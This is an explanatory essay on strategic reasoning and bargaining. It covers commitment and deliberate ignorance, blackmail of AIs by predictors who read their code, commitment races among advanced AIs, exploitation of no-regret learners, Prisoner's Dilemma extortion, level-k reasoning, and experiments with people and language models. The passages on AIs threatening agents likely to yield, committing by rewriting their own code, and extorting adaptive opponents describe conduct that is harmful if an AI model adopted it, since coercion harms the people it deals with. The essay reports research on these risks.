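Always writing 5 without looking does as well as always refusing, but the two approaches are hard to carry out for different reasons. An AI that looks and sees a 9 has to give up a dollar it could still have, and a human who doubts that it will do this has reason to write 9. An AI that doesn't look never faces that choice, but it has to convince the human that it isn't looking. It also gets less if a cautious human writes 3, taking $5 when an AI that looks would get $7.

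Soares and Fallenstein describe a case of blackmail in which an AI does far better with a fixed policy of refusing to pay than by deciding after the threat is made. A researcher who can predict the AI perfectly from its code has written a computer virus that, once released, will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million within a day. The cautious researcher will release the virus only if the AI seems sure to pay. An AI that decides after the release will pay, because $100 million is less than $150 million, so the researcher releases the virus. If the AI's policy is to refuse, the researcher predicts this and never makes the demand.

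Some blackmailers may go ahead whatever they predict. An agent that refuses loses $150 million to each of these, while an agent that pays loses $100 million to every blackmailer. Refusing is therefore better on average if more than a third of blackmailers would leave a refuser alone.

These policies make the original objection partly right. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent that chooses its policy in advance can always choose to do whatever gives the best outcome after looking, if that is the best policy. An agent that always acts that way cannot choose to refuse. Being able to look doesn't harm an agent that can pick any policy and convince the other side that it will follow it.

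### Do people see the value of not looking?

In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) had 254 people play a larger version of the number game at the University of Copenhagen. In each of 15 rounds, two players divided 100 points, worth about $3.60. The first mover made a demand, then the second mover did, and both got nothing if the demands added up to more than 100. Players kept their roles but changed partners at random.

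In one version, the second mover always saw the first mover's demand. In another, the second mover decided beforehand whether to see it, and the first mover learned of this decision before making a demand. The third version was the same as the second, except that the first mover didn't learn of the decision. The table gives averages in points.

| Second mover | First mover demanded | First mover earned | Second mover earned |
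|---|---|---|---|
| Had to look | 60.2 | 48.9 | 34.6 |
| Openly chose not to look | 49.6 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Openly chose to look | 63.3 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| Secretly chose not to look | 59.9 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| Secretly chose to look | 59.9 | 46.6 | 33.7 |

Second movers gained by refusing to look only if the first mover knew they had refused. If they refused in secret, they did very badly, because the first mover had no reason to ask for less. Players understood the secret version almost at once, and on average only 18 percent chose not to look. They took longer to understand the open version, where the share of second movers who refused to look rose from less than 40 percent at the start to more than 85 percent towards the end.

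Players who chose not to look may have differed in other ways from those who looked, so comparing whole groups is safer. Second movers who could openly decline to look averaged about 42 points, including rounds in which they looked, about 7 more than those who had to look.

First movers lost surprisingly little when their partners declined to look, because second movers who saw a large demand often refused it, even though refusing lost them points. In the version where they had to look, about 22 percent refused a demand of 65, and 70 percent refused a demand of 80. A second mover interested only in points would have accepted any demand that left them at least one. People who look therefore already follow something like the refusing policy, and much of the gain from not looking came from avoiding these failed deals.

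The players also benefited from having an obvious way to split. When the second mover openly declined to look, about 90 percent of first movers' demands were for exactly 50. Schelling found much the same when he asked people to divide $100 without communicating, and 36 out of 40 claimed $50. Where the fair share is less obvious, two players who can't see each other's demands may do much worse.

Poulsen and Roos also mention an experiment with two competing firms. A substantial share of players waited to see what their rival produced, even though moving early was always better for them. Poulsen and Roos suggest that players found the value of commitment harder to learn because the link between output and profit was more complicated.

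### Ignorance as an excuse

Not knowing can also help by making a selfish offer look innocent. Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, tested this with 592 participants in Cologne, each of whom played once. A proposer chose between two offers, and a responder either accepted the chosen offer or rejected it, leaving both players with nothing. One offer always paid the proposer €6, which was more than the other offer did. A random draw determined whether this offer was also better for the responder or gave the responder only €1, in which case the other offer would have paid both players nearly the same. The responder always knew the result of the draw.

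The next table shows how many responders were willing to accept the offer that gave them €1.

| Proposer's knowledge of the draw | Responders who accepted |
|---|---|
| Knew automatically | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Could not know | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Chose to find out | 14 of 35 (40%) |
| Chose not to find out | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Tried to find out, with a 50% chance of failing, and succeeded | 8 of 20 (40%) |
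| Did not know, either by choice or because the attempt failed | 21 of 31 (68%) |

Ignorance was a good excuse when it was unavoidable and may have been a weaker one when it was chosen. But the groups are small, so the difference between 40 and 58 percent could easily be chance, and the difference between 40 and 68 percent is only suggestive.

About a quarter of proposers chose not to find out when responders could see that choice, compared with 12 percent when responders couldn't. Some evidently considered how the responder would react. One explained that not finding out was an excuse to make the selfish offer.

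This excuse works only on people who care about intentions. A responder who cared only about money would take the €1 whatever the proposer knew. The human in the number game, by contrast, writes 5 because a 9 would earn her nothing from an AI that isn't looking.

Conrads and Irlenbusch describe an experiment by Poulsen and Tan that is closer to reading another agent's procedure. Responders stated the smallest offer they would accept, and proposers could look at this figure for free before making an offer. A third of proposers didn't look and offered half. Those who looked offered exactly the minimum. But responders set higher minimums when proposers could look, so the option partly worked against the proposers.

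Not knowing what is at stake can be a disadvantage. Conrads and Irlenbusch cite work by Roth and Murnighan in which negotiators offered less to opponents they knew were unaware of how much money there was to divide.

### Proving that one isn't looking

In the Copenhagen experiment, a computer enforced the second mover's decision and reported it to the first mover. Outside a laboratory, an agent that can look may be able to do so unnoticed.

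The human doesn't have to be certain, though. As with an imperfect predictor, she should write 5 if she thinks there is less than a 5/9 chance that the AI will secretly look and give way instead of writing 5.

Schelling observes that nobody can convincingly promise to forget something, so it is better never to have learned it. A buyer can send an agent who has authority to pay no more than $16,000, when the board that could raise the limit won't meet for months. The owner of a powerful AI could similarly leave the decision to a simple program that has no access to the other side. Schelling also suggests using a mediator who sees both offers and reveals only whether they are compatible.

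Giving up access may not be enough if the agent is very capable. Even without simulating the human, an AI that knows a lot about people might guess that she will write 9, and she might suspect this.

An agent that avoids looking also can't tell a reasonable demand from an outrageous one. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, Wolitzky (2022) analyses a game in which one player claims resources and another, who sees the claim only imperfectly, accepts it or fights. Conflict sometimes breaks out even though both know exactly what the other wants, and the risk is greater when the claim is harder to see. In Copenhagen, not looking reduced conflict, but each player could guess that the other would ask for 50.

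### Commitment races

If committing first is an advantage, both sides will want to do it. Schelling considered a case where the buyer and seller of the house must bargain by letter, and an offer binds its writer as soon as it is signed. The buyer may sign a letter offering $16,000 while the seller is signing one that demands $19,000. When the letters arrive, neither can back down, and they lose a sale that both wanted.

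Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that advanced AI systems could fall into the same trap. The argument concerns agents that consider only the expected consequences of their actions, not how they came to face their options. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to any credible threat it learns about. It therefore has reason to commit before learning what others have committed to. Which agent commits "first" depends on how much each had learned about the other when it committed, not on which acted earlier in time.

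The result can be bad even if both agents only mean to protect themselves. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each commit to punishing bullies, but use different definitions of a fair bargain. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

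Suppose they are dividing $10, and a rule caps the first AI's share at $6. The Nash solution gives each of them $5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the money in the ratio 6 to 10, which gives the first AI $3.75 and the second $6.25. If the first insists on $5 and the second on $6.25, their demands add up to $11.25, and both get nothing because each regards the other as a bully and won't give way.

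One objection is that an intelligent agent would foresee this and make a more sensible commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes agents to commit before they have thought enough to find one. Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that people are bad at binding themselves, whereas an AI might bind itself by changing its code. Some AIs might also be hard to retaliate against, or have little reason to worry about their reputations. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is big, and describes the claims as weakly held.

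Refusing to look is one way to compete in this race, since an agent can't give in to a commitment it hasn't learned about. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed this as the solution, with neither agent simulating the other before making its own commitment. Its author described some doubts about the argument and three days later reported a potentially fatal flaw. The more modest claim that remained was that the proposal could keep a small overlap between two commitments from causing a disaster.

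### Commitments that can change

An agent that commits early may later think of something that would have changed its mind. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose a compromise for agents that choose a policy before observing anything. Such an agent should normally keep to its policy, but if it thinks of a new possibility, it should switch to the policy it ought to have chosen at the start with that possibility in mind.

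One example is a game of Chicken between a driver and a predictor who can foresee everything she will do. She gets 0 if she goes straight and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor goes straight, and −10 if they crash.

1. The driver commits to going straight whatever happens. She expects the predictor to foresee this and swerve.
2. She sees the predictor going straight. It now occurs to her for the first time that some predictors may be "crazy" and never swerve.
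3. She asks what probability, c, she should have given to a crazy predictor at the start. Always going straight would then have cost her 10c on average. A policy of swerving when the predictor goes straight would have cost her 1, because a normal predictor would have taken advantage of it.
4. If c is more than 1/10, she swerves. A closed-minded driver would keep going and crash.

*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes another case where sticking to one's original beliefs looks doubtful. A predictor asks you for money because a coin landed one way, and says it would have rewarded you if the coin had landed the other way and it had predicted you would pay. You pay, because this was a good bet before the toss. A week later the predictor makes the same request about the same toss. By your original beliefs, the odds are still even, so you have the same reason to pay again.

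Others can exploit the compromise. A normal predictor who knows how the driver reasons can deliberately go straight to make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot in general both follow the policy that is best by its revised beliefs and be safe from such manipulation. They prefer to accept the manipulation, because the alternative is to keep to a plan that the agent now thinks was a mistake.

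Commenting on *Open-minded updatelessness*, Dagon objected that any way of revoking a commitment makes the commitment less valuable. The reply was that the agent loses nothing in expectation, judged by the beliefs it now thinks it should have started with.

The same trouble could arise for an AI that refuses bad splits in the number game. Suppose it had never considered that some humans write 9 regardless. When it sees a 9, it might decide that it should have expected fewer than a fifth of humans to adapt, and so it might give way. A human who foresaw this would write 9 for that reason. Macé and colleagues note that an open-minded agent might therefore want to make itself closed-minded, especially if others find a fixed policy easier to simulate, but it would then commit itself before it had thought of everything.

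## When does the reader win?

In the number game and in Chicken, the reader does badly because the other player knows about the reading and chooses with it in mind. A reader does much better in a zero-sum game, where the players' interests conflict completely and reading can help only the reader. A reader can also profit when both sides could gain from a deal, if the other player decided how to choose without considering that someone might read it.

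### What is a correct guess worth?

Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors and the loser of each round pays the winner one point. The reader guesses the opponent's next move correctly with probability p, and plays the move that beats it. After a wrong guess, the opponent's actual move either ties with the reader's or beats it. If these are equally likely, the reader loses with probability (1 − p)/2, so its average gain per round is

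p − (1 − p)/2 = (3p − 1)/2

| Correct guesses | Gain per round | Gain over 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 33⅓% (chance) | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.1 | 30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 75 |
| 67% | 0.5 | 150 |
| 100% | 1 | 300 |

A small advantage is hard to notice at first. A reader who guesses correctly 40 percent of the time wins 40 percent of rounds and loses 30 percent. But after 300 rounds, this reader has about a 98 percent chance of being ahead.

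### Reading people's habits

A fairly simple program can predict people well enough to beat them at rock-paper-scissors. In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020), 52 students at Zhejiang University each played 300 rounds against such a program. They knew their opponent was a computer, and they earned more money if they did better. The program beat more than 95 percent of them.

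The program combined several predictors. One predicted a student's next move from their last move, based on what that student had usually played after it. Another did the same with the last two moves, and so on, up to five moves for most students and ten for the rest. In each round, the program used whichever predictor had done best over the last five or ten rounds. The best predictor varied greatly from one student to another.

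The program won by an average of about 37 points, which by the formula above means that it guessed correctly about 42 percent of the time. Against one student, it won 198 rounds and lost 47. Another student finished 4 points ahead of it, but this could easily have been luck, since two players who choose at random finish at least 10 points apart about half the time.

The students chose rock slightly too often, about 107 times in 300. Always playing paper would have beaten them by about 10 points, even if they never noticed. Most of the program's advantage therefore came from patterns in the order of their moves.

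These patterns differ between people. Zhang, Moisan and Gonzalez (2021), in *Rock-Paper-Scissors Play*, studied 90 people who played each other in pairs for 100 rounds. For 36 of them, the next move depended on whether they had just won, lost or tied. Some of these players tended to repeat a winning move and change a losing one, while others did the opposite. The other 54 showed no clear link between the result of one round and their next move.

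The Zhejiang students could have protected themselves by rolling a die to choose each move. However good the program was, they would on average have broken even and earned 50 yuan instead of about 44.

### Can people and language models find the pattern?

People can also read programs, as long as the pattern is simple. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) analysed games in which 218 people each played 300 rounds against one of seven bots. Each bot followed a fixed pattern 90 percent of the time.

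| What the bot's next move depended on | Rounds people won |
|---|---|
| Its own or its opponent's last move | 58–67% |
| Whether it had just won, lost or tied | 40–41% |
| Both the last result and how it had last changed its move | 34% (chance) |

The researchers also built an agent from the language model GPT-4o. It proposed explanations of a bot's behaviour and tested them against the bot's later moves, and it had much the same difficulties as people. But when the researchers gave it a description of each bot's strategy, it won more than 80 percent of rounds against six of the seven bots. Access to the strategy made up for the agent's main weakness, which was thinking of the right pattern rather than using it.

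Later models are better at finding patterns for themselves. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 411 people who had played against 15 bots. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did against the bots that followed fixed patterns. People eventually reached similar win rates, so the models' advantage came largely from finding the patterns sooner. The smaller GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the game went on. Neither the people nor the models did better than chance against the most complex of these bots.

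To explain the difference, the researchers searched for short programs that would reproduce each player's choices. The program that best described people counted how often the opponent had played each move. The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro counted how often each move had followed each other move, and the one for GPT-5.1 used an even larger table. These programs are only hypotheses about how the players think. But none of them allowed for an opponent who was also making predictions, and both people and models did worse against bots that tracked their moves.

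Some models can cope with an opponent that predicts them. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested people and models against three bots. One made no predictions, one predicted its opponent's habits, and one allowed for an opponent who was predicting it. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three, and its scores rose as the bots became more sophisticated, while people's scores fell slightly. A DeepSeek model did worse than people overall.

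The same researchers tested models in a game where an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the employee's past choices. DeepSeek, as the employee, shirked in almost 99 percent of rounds and averaged 18 points. When the researchers had it predict the employer's choice before each round, it averaged 25, close to the 27 that people earned. Its predictions were no better than chance. It probably did better because it had begun to vary its choices, which made them harder for the employer to predict.

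### Exploiting a learning algorithm

Many programs use a learning algorithm to adapt, and an opponent who knows this can take advantage of it. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing its best single action in every round. If it earned 600 points over 1,000 rounds and could have earned 650 by always playing the same action, its regret is 50, or 0.05 a round. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, whatever the opponent does.

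Suppose the row player in the commitment game uses a no-regret algorithm, and the column player knows this. In every round, the column player can choose Left with probability slightly below one third. Up is then the row player's best action, so the algorithm must eventually play Up in nearly every round. The column player therefore averages almost 2⅓, as it would if it could openly commit to those probabilities.

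In this version of the game, the reader is the column player and the Stackelberg leader. It knows how the row player will adapt, while the row player only reacts to what the column player has already done. In the earlier versions, the reader responded to the party it was reading, so that party was the leader.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves in general that, in a long two-player game, a player facing a no-regret learner can average at least as much as a Stackelberg leader, or as close to it as they like. The reader doesn't need to know which no-regret algorithm the learner uses. The proof assumes that the learner has no action it could always replace with one at least as good.

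The reader can't average more than this in the long run if the learner has only two actions, as in the commitment game, or if the players' interests conflict completely. A no-regret learner would therefore break even at rock-paper-scissors over a long enough game, even against someone who had its code but couldn't foresee its random choices.

The reader can sometimes do better if the learner has three or more actions and mostly plays the one that would have earned it the most so far. Several popular algorithms work this way. The table shows an example adapted from Deng and colleagues, with the reader's payoff first.

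| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

A reader that commits to fixed probabilities can get no more than 0 here. It would like the learner to choose Right while it plays Bottom, but if it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner will prefer Middle. Over 1,000 rounds, however, the reader can do this:

1. It plays Top for 500 rounds. The learner settles on Left, which earns it 50 points in total. Right would have earned it 0, and Middle −500.
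2. The reader switches to Bottom. Left now loses the learner a point each round, so after 50 rounds its total has fallen to 0 and the learner changes to Right.
3. For the last 450 rounds, the reader gets 2 points a round. Middle would now be better for the learner, but its total is still negative because of the first 500 rounds.

The reader finishes with 900 points, an average of 0.9 a round. The learner finishes with 0, the same as it would have earned by playing Middle or Right throughout, so it has no regret.

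The learner does have swap regret. For each action the learner played, this measures how much more it would have earned by playing another action in just those rounds. If the learner had played Middle every time it played Right, it would have earned 450 more points. Deng and colleagues proved that if a learner's swap regret per round shrinks towards zero, the reader can average no more than a Stackelberg leader in the long run.

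The reader's guarantee is weaker against several learners at once. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two learners in which the reader gets less than a Stackelberg leader would. The reader can still secure the payoff it would get as leader in a version of the game where a mediator coordinates the learners' responses.

In repeated auctions, a seller can take a buyer's entire gain from trade if the buyer bids using certain ordinary no-regret learning algorithms. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) cites this result from earlier work.

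They then ask which algorithm a learner should use if it knows its opponent will read the algorithm and respond as profitably as it can. The learner can now lead by choosing its algorithm first. Even if it is unsure what its opponent wants, it can quickly compute the best no-regret algorithm. This algorithm in effect offers each kind of opponent a particular pattern of play, and switches to a no-swap-regret algorithm if the opponent departs from that pattern. Finding the best algorithm without the no-regret requirement seems much harder, unless the game is small or there are only a few kinds of opponent.

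### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Players can cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma without benefiting equally. In *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) identified simple strategies, known as extortion, that let one player claim an unfair share of the payoff. These strategies work against opponents who adjust their play to maximize their own score.

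Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. One extortionate strategy starts by defecting and then looks only at the last round:

- If both players cooperated, it cooperates with probability 9/13, or about 69 percent.
- If it defected and the other player cooperated, it cooperates with probability 7/13, or about 54 percent.
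- If the other player defected, it defects.

Over a long game, the extortioner's average gain above 1 is three times the other player's, whatever the other player does. The table shows what happens if the other player cooperates at a fixed rate.

| Other player cooperates | Other player gets | Extortioner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

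A player that merely adapts will find that cooperating more always raises its score, and will end up cooperating all the time. The extortioner then gets more than the 3 points it would get from mutual cooperation. It only has to know that the other player adapts, so it doesn't need the other player's code.

Press and Dyson concluded that the other player can do better only with a theory of mind, which means thinking about what the extortioner wants. A player who understands that the extortioner depends on their cooperation can withhold it until the terms improve. The game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Always defecting, rather than always cooperating, lowers the other player's payoff by 0.91 a round but lowers the extortioner's by 2.73.

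This pressure works only if the extortioner can change its strategy. If it is a fixed program, the player who refuses to cooperate just loses 0.91 a round. Two such programs playing each other would both defect in every round, since neither cooperates until the other does.

### Does extortion work on people?

People resist extortion, at least when they don't know whether their opponent is a person. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), people played 60 rounds against a computer program without being told what their opponent was. Some faced an extortionate program, and others faced a generous one, which always cooperated after they had cooperated and sometimes after they had defected. The extortionate programs outscored all their human opponents but earned less than the generous programs, because people refused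 to cooperate fully with them, even though this lowered their own earnings too.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, ran a similar experiment with 256 students. They varied the length of the game (60 or 500 rounds) and whether they told the students that their opponent was a computer. Extortion earned more than generosity only when the game was long and the students had been told their opponent was a computer. In that case, the extortionate programs averaged 2.94 a round and the generous ones 2.26.

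Over those 500 rounds, students' rate of cooperation with the extortionate programs rose from 56 percent in the first 100 rounds to 76 percent in the last 100. The programs' average payoff was still slightly below the 3 that constant mutual cooperation would have given them, though it reached 3.13 in the last 60 rounds.

The researchers suggest that people care less about fairness when they are playing a machine, and that they need time to learn how a partly random strategy works. Players also have less reason to punish a program that may be unable to respond. Understanding the extortioner can therefore lead a player to give in, if they learn that it won't change.

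D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people succeeded in extorting one another only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

Power helps too. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one member of each group could replace another. Of the 29 people with this power, 13 became extortioners. They earned 27.1 cents on average, compared with 22.1 cents for those who didn't extort and 16.1 cents for the extortioners' partners.

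### Blackmailing an agent whose code is known

In the virus case from Soares and Fallenstein, the researcher reads the AI's code before deciding whether to threaten it. An AI that would give in pays the researcher $100 million, while one that would refuse is never threatened.

Without reading the code, the researcher would be gambling, because the virus would cost them at least $150 million if the AI refused to pay. If the AI pays with probability q, the researcher's average gain in millions is at most 100q − 150(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above 60 percent. A researcher who thought the AI was equally likely to pay or refuse would expect to lose at least $25 million by releasing the virus. A researcher who can read the code would release the virus only if the AI would pay, which guarantees a gain of $100 million in that case and avoids the loss otherwise. An AI that refuses also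 benefits from being read accurately, because it would lose $150 million if the researcher wrongly expected it to pay and released the virus.

An AI that resists one kind of blackmail may be vulnerable to another. In a second case from Soares and Fallenstein, there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost an AI $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal is coming and can predict whether the AI would pay $100 million if asked. The researcher messages the AI to ask for the money if either the scandal is coming or the AI would pay, but not both. The message explains this rule.

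An AI that follows evidential decision theory judges an action by what the action would be evidence for. It reasons that if it pays, there must be no scandal, so it loses only $100 million, but if it refuses, there must be a scandal, so it loses $150 million. It therefore pays, although paying does not affect whether there is a scandal.

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
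| AI that would pay | Gets the message and loses $100 million | Gets no message and loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| AI that would refuse | Gets no message and loses nothing | Gets the message and loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

An AI that follows causal decision theory considers only what its action causes, so it refuses here. But it pays in the virus case, because once the researcher has released the virus, paying prevents a larger loss. A researcher who knows which theory the AI follows can choose the threat that works on it. An AI that picks the best policy before receiving any message would refuse in both cases.

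## Do people who reason more deeply earn more?

A player without an opponent's code or a record of their past moves can still try to predict what the opponent will do by imagining how they will think. The opponent may be doing the same. People who take this reasoning a step further than others tend to earn more, but a player who goes several steps further can earn less than one who hasn't thought about the opponent at all.

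### Levels of reasoning

The economist Rosemarie Nagel brought a guessing game into the laboratory. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. People who ignore the others might pick anything, so their average would be about 50. A player who expects this picks two-thirds of 50, or 33. A player who expects everyone else to pick 33 picks 22, and one more step leads to 15. If everyone kept reasoning this way forever, they would all pick 0, which is the Nash equilibrium.

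This is level-k reasoning. A level-0 player follows a simple habit, and a player at any higher level k plays a best response to level k − 1. In this game, the level-1 player picks 33, the level-2 player picks 22 and the level-3 player picks 15.

Players who reason at higher levels don't always win. If everyone else in a large group picks 33, the target is 22, so a level-2 player, who picks 22, wins. A level-5 player picks 7 and loses, because 7 is further from 22 than 33 is.

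In Camerer, Ho and Chong's cognitive hierarchy model, players instead respond to a mixture of all the levels below their own. If a level-2 player thinks there are twice as many level-1 players as level-0 players, she expects an average of 39 and picks 26 instead of 22. The levels follow a Poisson distribution, so the average level alone determines how common each level is.

### One step ahead

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) presents a game that makes a player's level easier to recognise. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they request. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels. Asking for 20 is the obvious starting point, so a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18, and so on. The table shows what a player earns.

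| Player asks for | Opponent asks for 20 | Opponent asks for 19 | Opponent asks for 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 19 | 39 | 19 | 19 |
| 18 | 18 | 38 | 18 |
| 17 | 17 | 17 | 37 |

Against an opponent who asks for 20, a player who reasons one step ahead earns 39. A player who reasons two steps ahead earns 18, less than the 20 they would have earned by asking for 20 without thinking. In this game, deeper reasoning earns more only when the player is exactly one step ahead of the opponent.

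Arad and Rubinstein gave this game to 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University who had not studied game theory. Another 72 students played a version in which asking for 20 also won the bonus if the other player asked for 11. The next table shows the share of students who made each request and the average amount it would have earned against a randomly chosen student in the same version.

| Request | Level | Basic version: share | Basic version: earnings | Second version: share | Second version: earnings |
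|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6% | 20.0 | 13% | 20.2 |
| 19 | 1 | 12% | 20.2 | 47% | 21.6 |
| 18 | 2 | 30% | 20.4 | 22% | 27.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 32% | 23.0 | 10% | 21.4 |
| 16 | 4 | 6% | 22.4 | 4% | 18.0 |
| 15 | 5 | 1% | 16.2 | 0% | 15.8 |

In the basic version, students who reasoned at level 3 earned the most, and those at level 5 earned less than those at level 0. Asking for 20 was more attractive in the second version, and many more students asked for 19 because they expected others to ask for 20. Students at level 2 then earned the most, and going one step further to level 3 lowered a student's average earnings by 6 shekels.

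The students' written explanations suggest that most of them reasoned in steps. Almost all who asked for 17, 18 or 19 in the basic version described doing so. Those who asked for less were often guessing, and only one described a fourth step. The cost of a lower request doesn't explain why most students stopped by the third step. In a third version, every number from 11 to 19 guaranteed the same 17 shekels, and 84 percent of the 53 players still chose a number from 17 to 20.

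Arad and Rubinstein infer that students stopped because they didn't expect others to take more than two steps. They also mention a possible mental limit. Most people cannot follow a sentence with four layers of thinking, such as one about what Ann thinks Bob thinks Ann thinks Bob thinks.

Seeing the other student's request before choosing would have been worth much more in this game than reasoning more deeply. A player who could do this would have averaged 35.7 shekels in the basic version, compared with 23 for always asking for 17. The player would do even better if the other students knew about this advantage, because their best choice would then be to ask for 20, and the player would get 39.

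### Ability and learning

In *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, Gill and Prowse (2016) tested whether better reasoners earn more when they play the same people repeatedly. They gave 780 students at the University of Arizona a half-hour test of nonverbal reasoning, then put them in groups of three to play a guessing game. In each of ten rounds, each player picked a number, and the player whose number was closest to 70 percent of the group's average won $6. Everyone saw all three numbers after each round and knew whether each member had scored in the top or bottom half of their session on the test.

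In the first round, students in the top half by ability picked almost the same number on average (42.9) as those in the bottom half (43.6). But in groups that mixed the two, top-half students earned $3.56 more over the ten rounds, in a game that paid $20 on average. By the last round, they were earning 79 cents more per round. The two halves picked similar numbers on average, so the top-half students must have gained by picking better numbers at particular moments.

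Groups of three top-half students earned the same total as groups of three bottom-half students, because every group divided $6 a round. The top-half groups did come closer to the equilibrium, with all three members picking 0 in 29 percent of their last two rounds, compared with 13 percent for the bottom-half groups.

Gill and Prowse then estimated the level of each kind of student. They assumed that a level-0 player copies the group's average from the previous round, and that a player at each higher level picks 0.7 times the number picked one level below. After an average of 40, for example, level 1 picks 28, level 2 about 20, level 3 about 14 and level 4 about 10. They used these estimates to simulate what a player would earn in rounds 2 to 10 by sticking to one level.

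| Player's level | Earnings against two top-half students | Earnings against two bottom-half students |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $7.83 | $8.41 |
| 1 | $14.00 | $15.22 |
| 2 | $19.14 | $21.03 |
| 3 | $21.96 | $23.53 |
| 4 | $22.59 | $23.18 |

Each of the first two steps adds between $5 and $7, and the third adds less than $3. The fourth adds 63 cents against top-half students and loses 35 cents against bottom-half students, who take longer to lower their numbers.

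The real students averaged about level 2 in the top-half groups and level 1.6 in the bottom-half groups, so most could have earned more by reasoning more deeply. But these gains are for one player changing alone. If all three moved up a level, they would still have only $6 to divide.

Top-half students also adapted to their opponents. Their average level was 1.97 when both partners were in the top half and 1.76 in mixed groups. Bottom-half students didn't measurably adapt, and this cost them money when they faced more able opponents.

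Among the 270 students who also filled in personality questionnaires, those who were more agreeable and emotionally stable earned more. A rise of one standard deviation in this trait was worth 13 cents a round, about the same as a similar rise in the reasoning score. Gill and Prowse cite evidence that agreeable people are better at working out what others are thinking.

### How far is it worth thinking?

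People may play at a lower level than they could reach. Someone who can follow five steps of reasoning should play at level 3 if they expect a level-2 opponent. In the model in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014), people behave as if they take another step whenever its value, which depends on the stakes, is at least as great as the mental effort it requires. They then choose an action based on how many steps they think their opponent has taken. They can't respond to steps they haven't thought of, so they play at their own limit against an opponent who seems more sophisticated.

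Alaoui and Penta tested this on 120 students in Barcelona with a modified 11–20 game, in which players who made the same request each got an extra 10 tokens. They grouped half the students by subject (maths and science or humanities) and the other half by their scores on a set of puzzles. They expected students to regard the maths and science students and the high scorers as more sophisticated players. The table shows the average request when the bonus for undercutting the opponent by one was 20 or 80 tokens.

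| Player | Opponent | Bonus of 20 | Bonus of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist or high scorer | Same group | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| Scientist or high scorer | Other group | 17.7 | 17.1 |
| Humanities student or low scorer | Same group | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| Humanities student or low scorer | Other group | 16.8 | 15.6 |

With the smaller bonus, scientists and high scorers asked for slightly more against the other group, as they would if they expected that group to take fewer steps. The difference was clearer when they played against a number that someone in the other group had chosen for a game against a fellow member, and their requests then averaged 18.0. With the larger bonus, these differences mostly disappeared.

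The humanities students and low scorers asked for less than the others, but this doesn't show that they reasoned more deeply. In Tel Aviv, the lowest requests were mostly guesses.

All the averages fell when the bonus rose, as the model predicts. But a larger bonus can also lower a request without any extra reasoning. Suppose a student expects 35 percent of opponents to ask for 19, 45 percent for 18 and 20 percent for 17. With a bonus of 20, asking for 18 earns 29.5 tokens on average and asking for 17 earns 28. With a bonus of 80, asking for 18 earns 50.5 and asking for 17 earns 55, so the student should switch from 18 to 17 even though their view of the opponents hasn't changed.

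The students had little to gain from finding the equilibrium. In this version of the game, the only equilibrium without randomising is for both players to ask for 11, but asking for 11 earned the least of any request in nearly every condition. The best request was 17 or 18.

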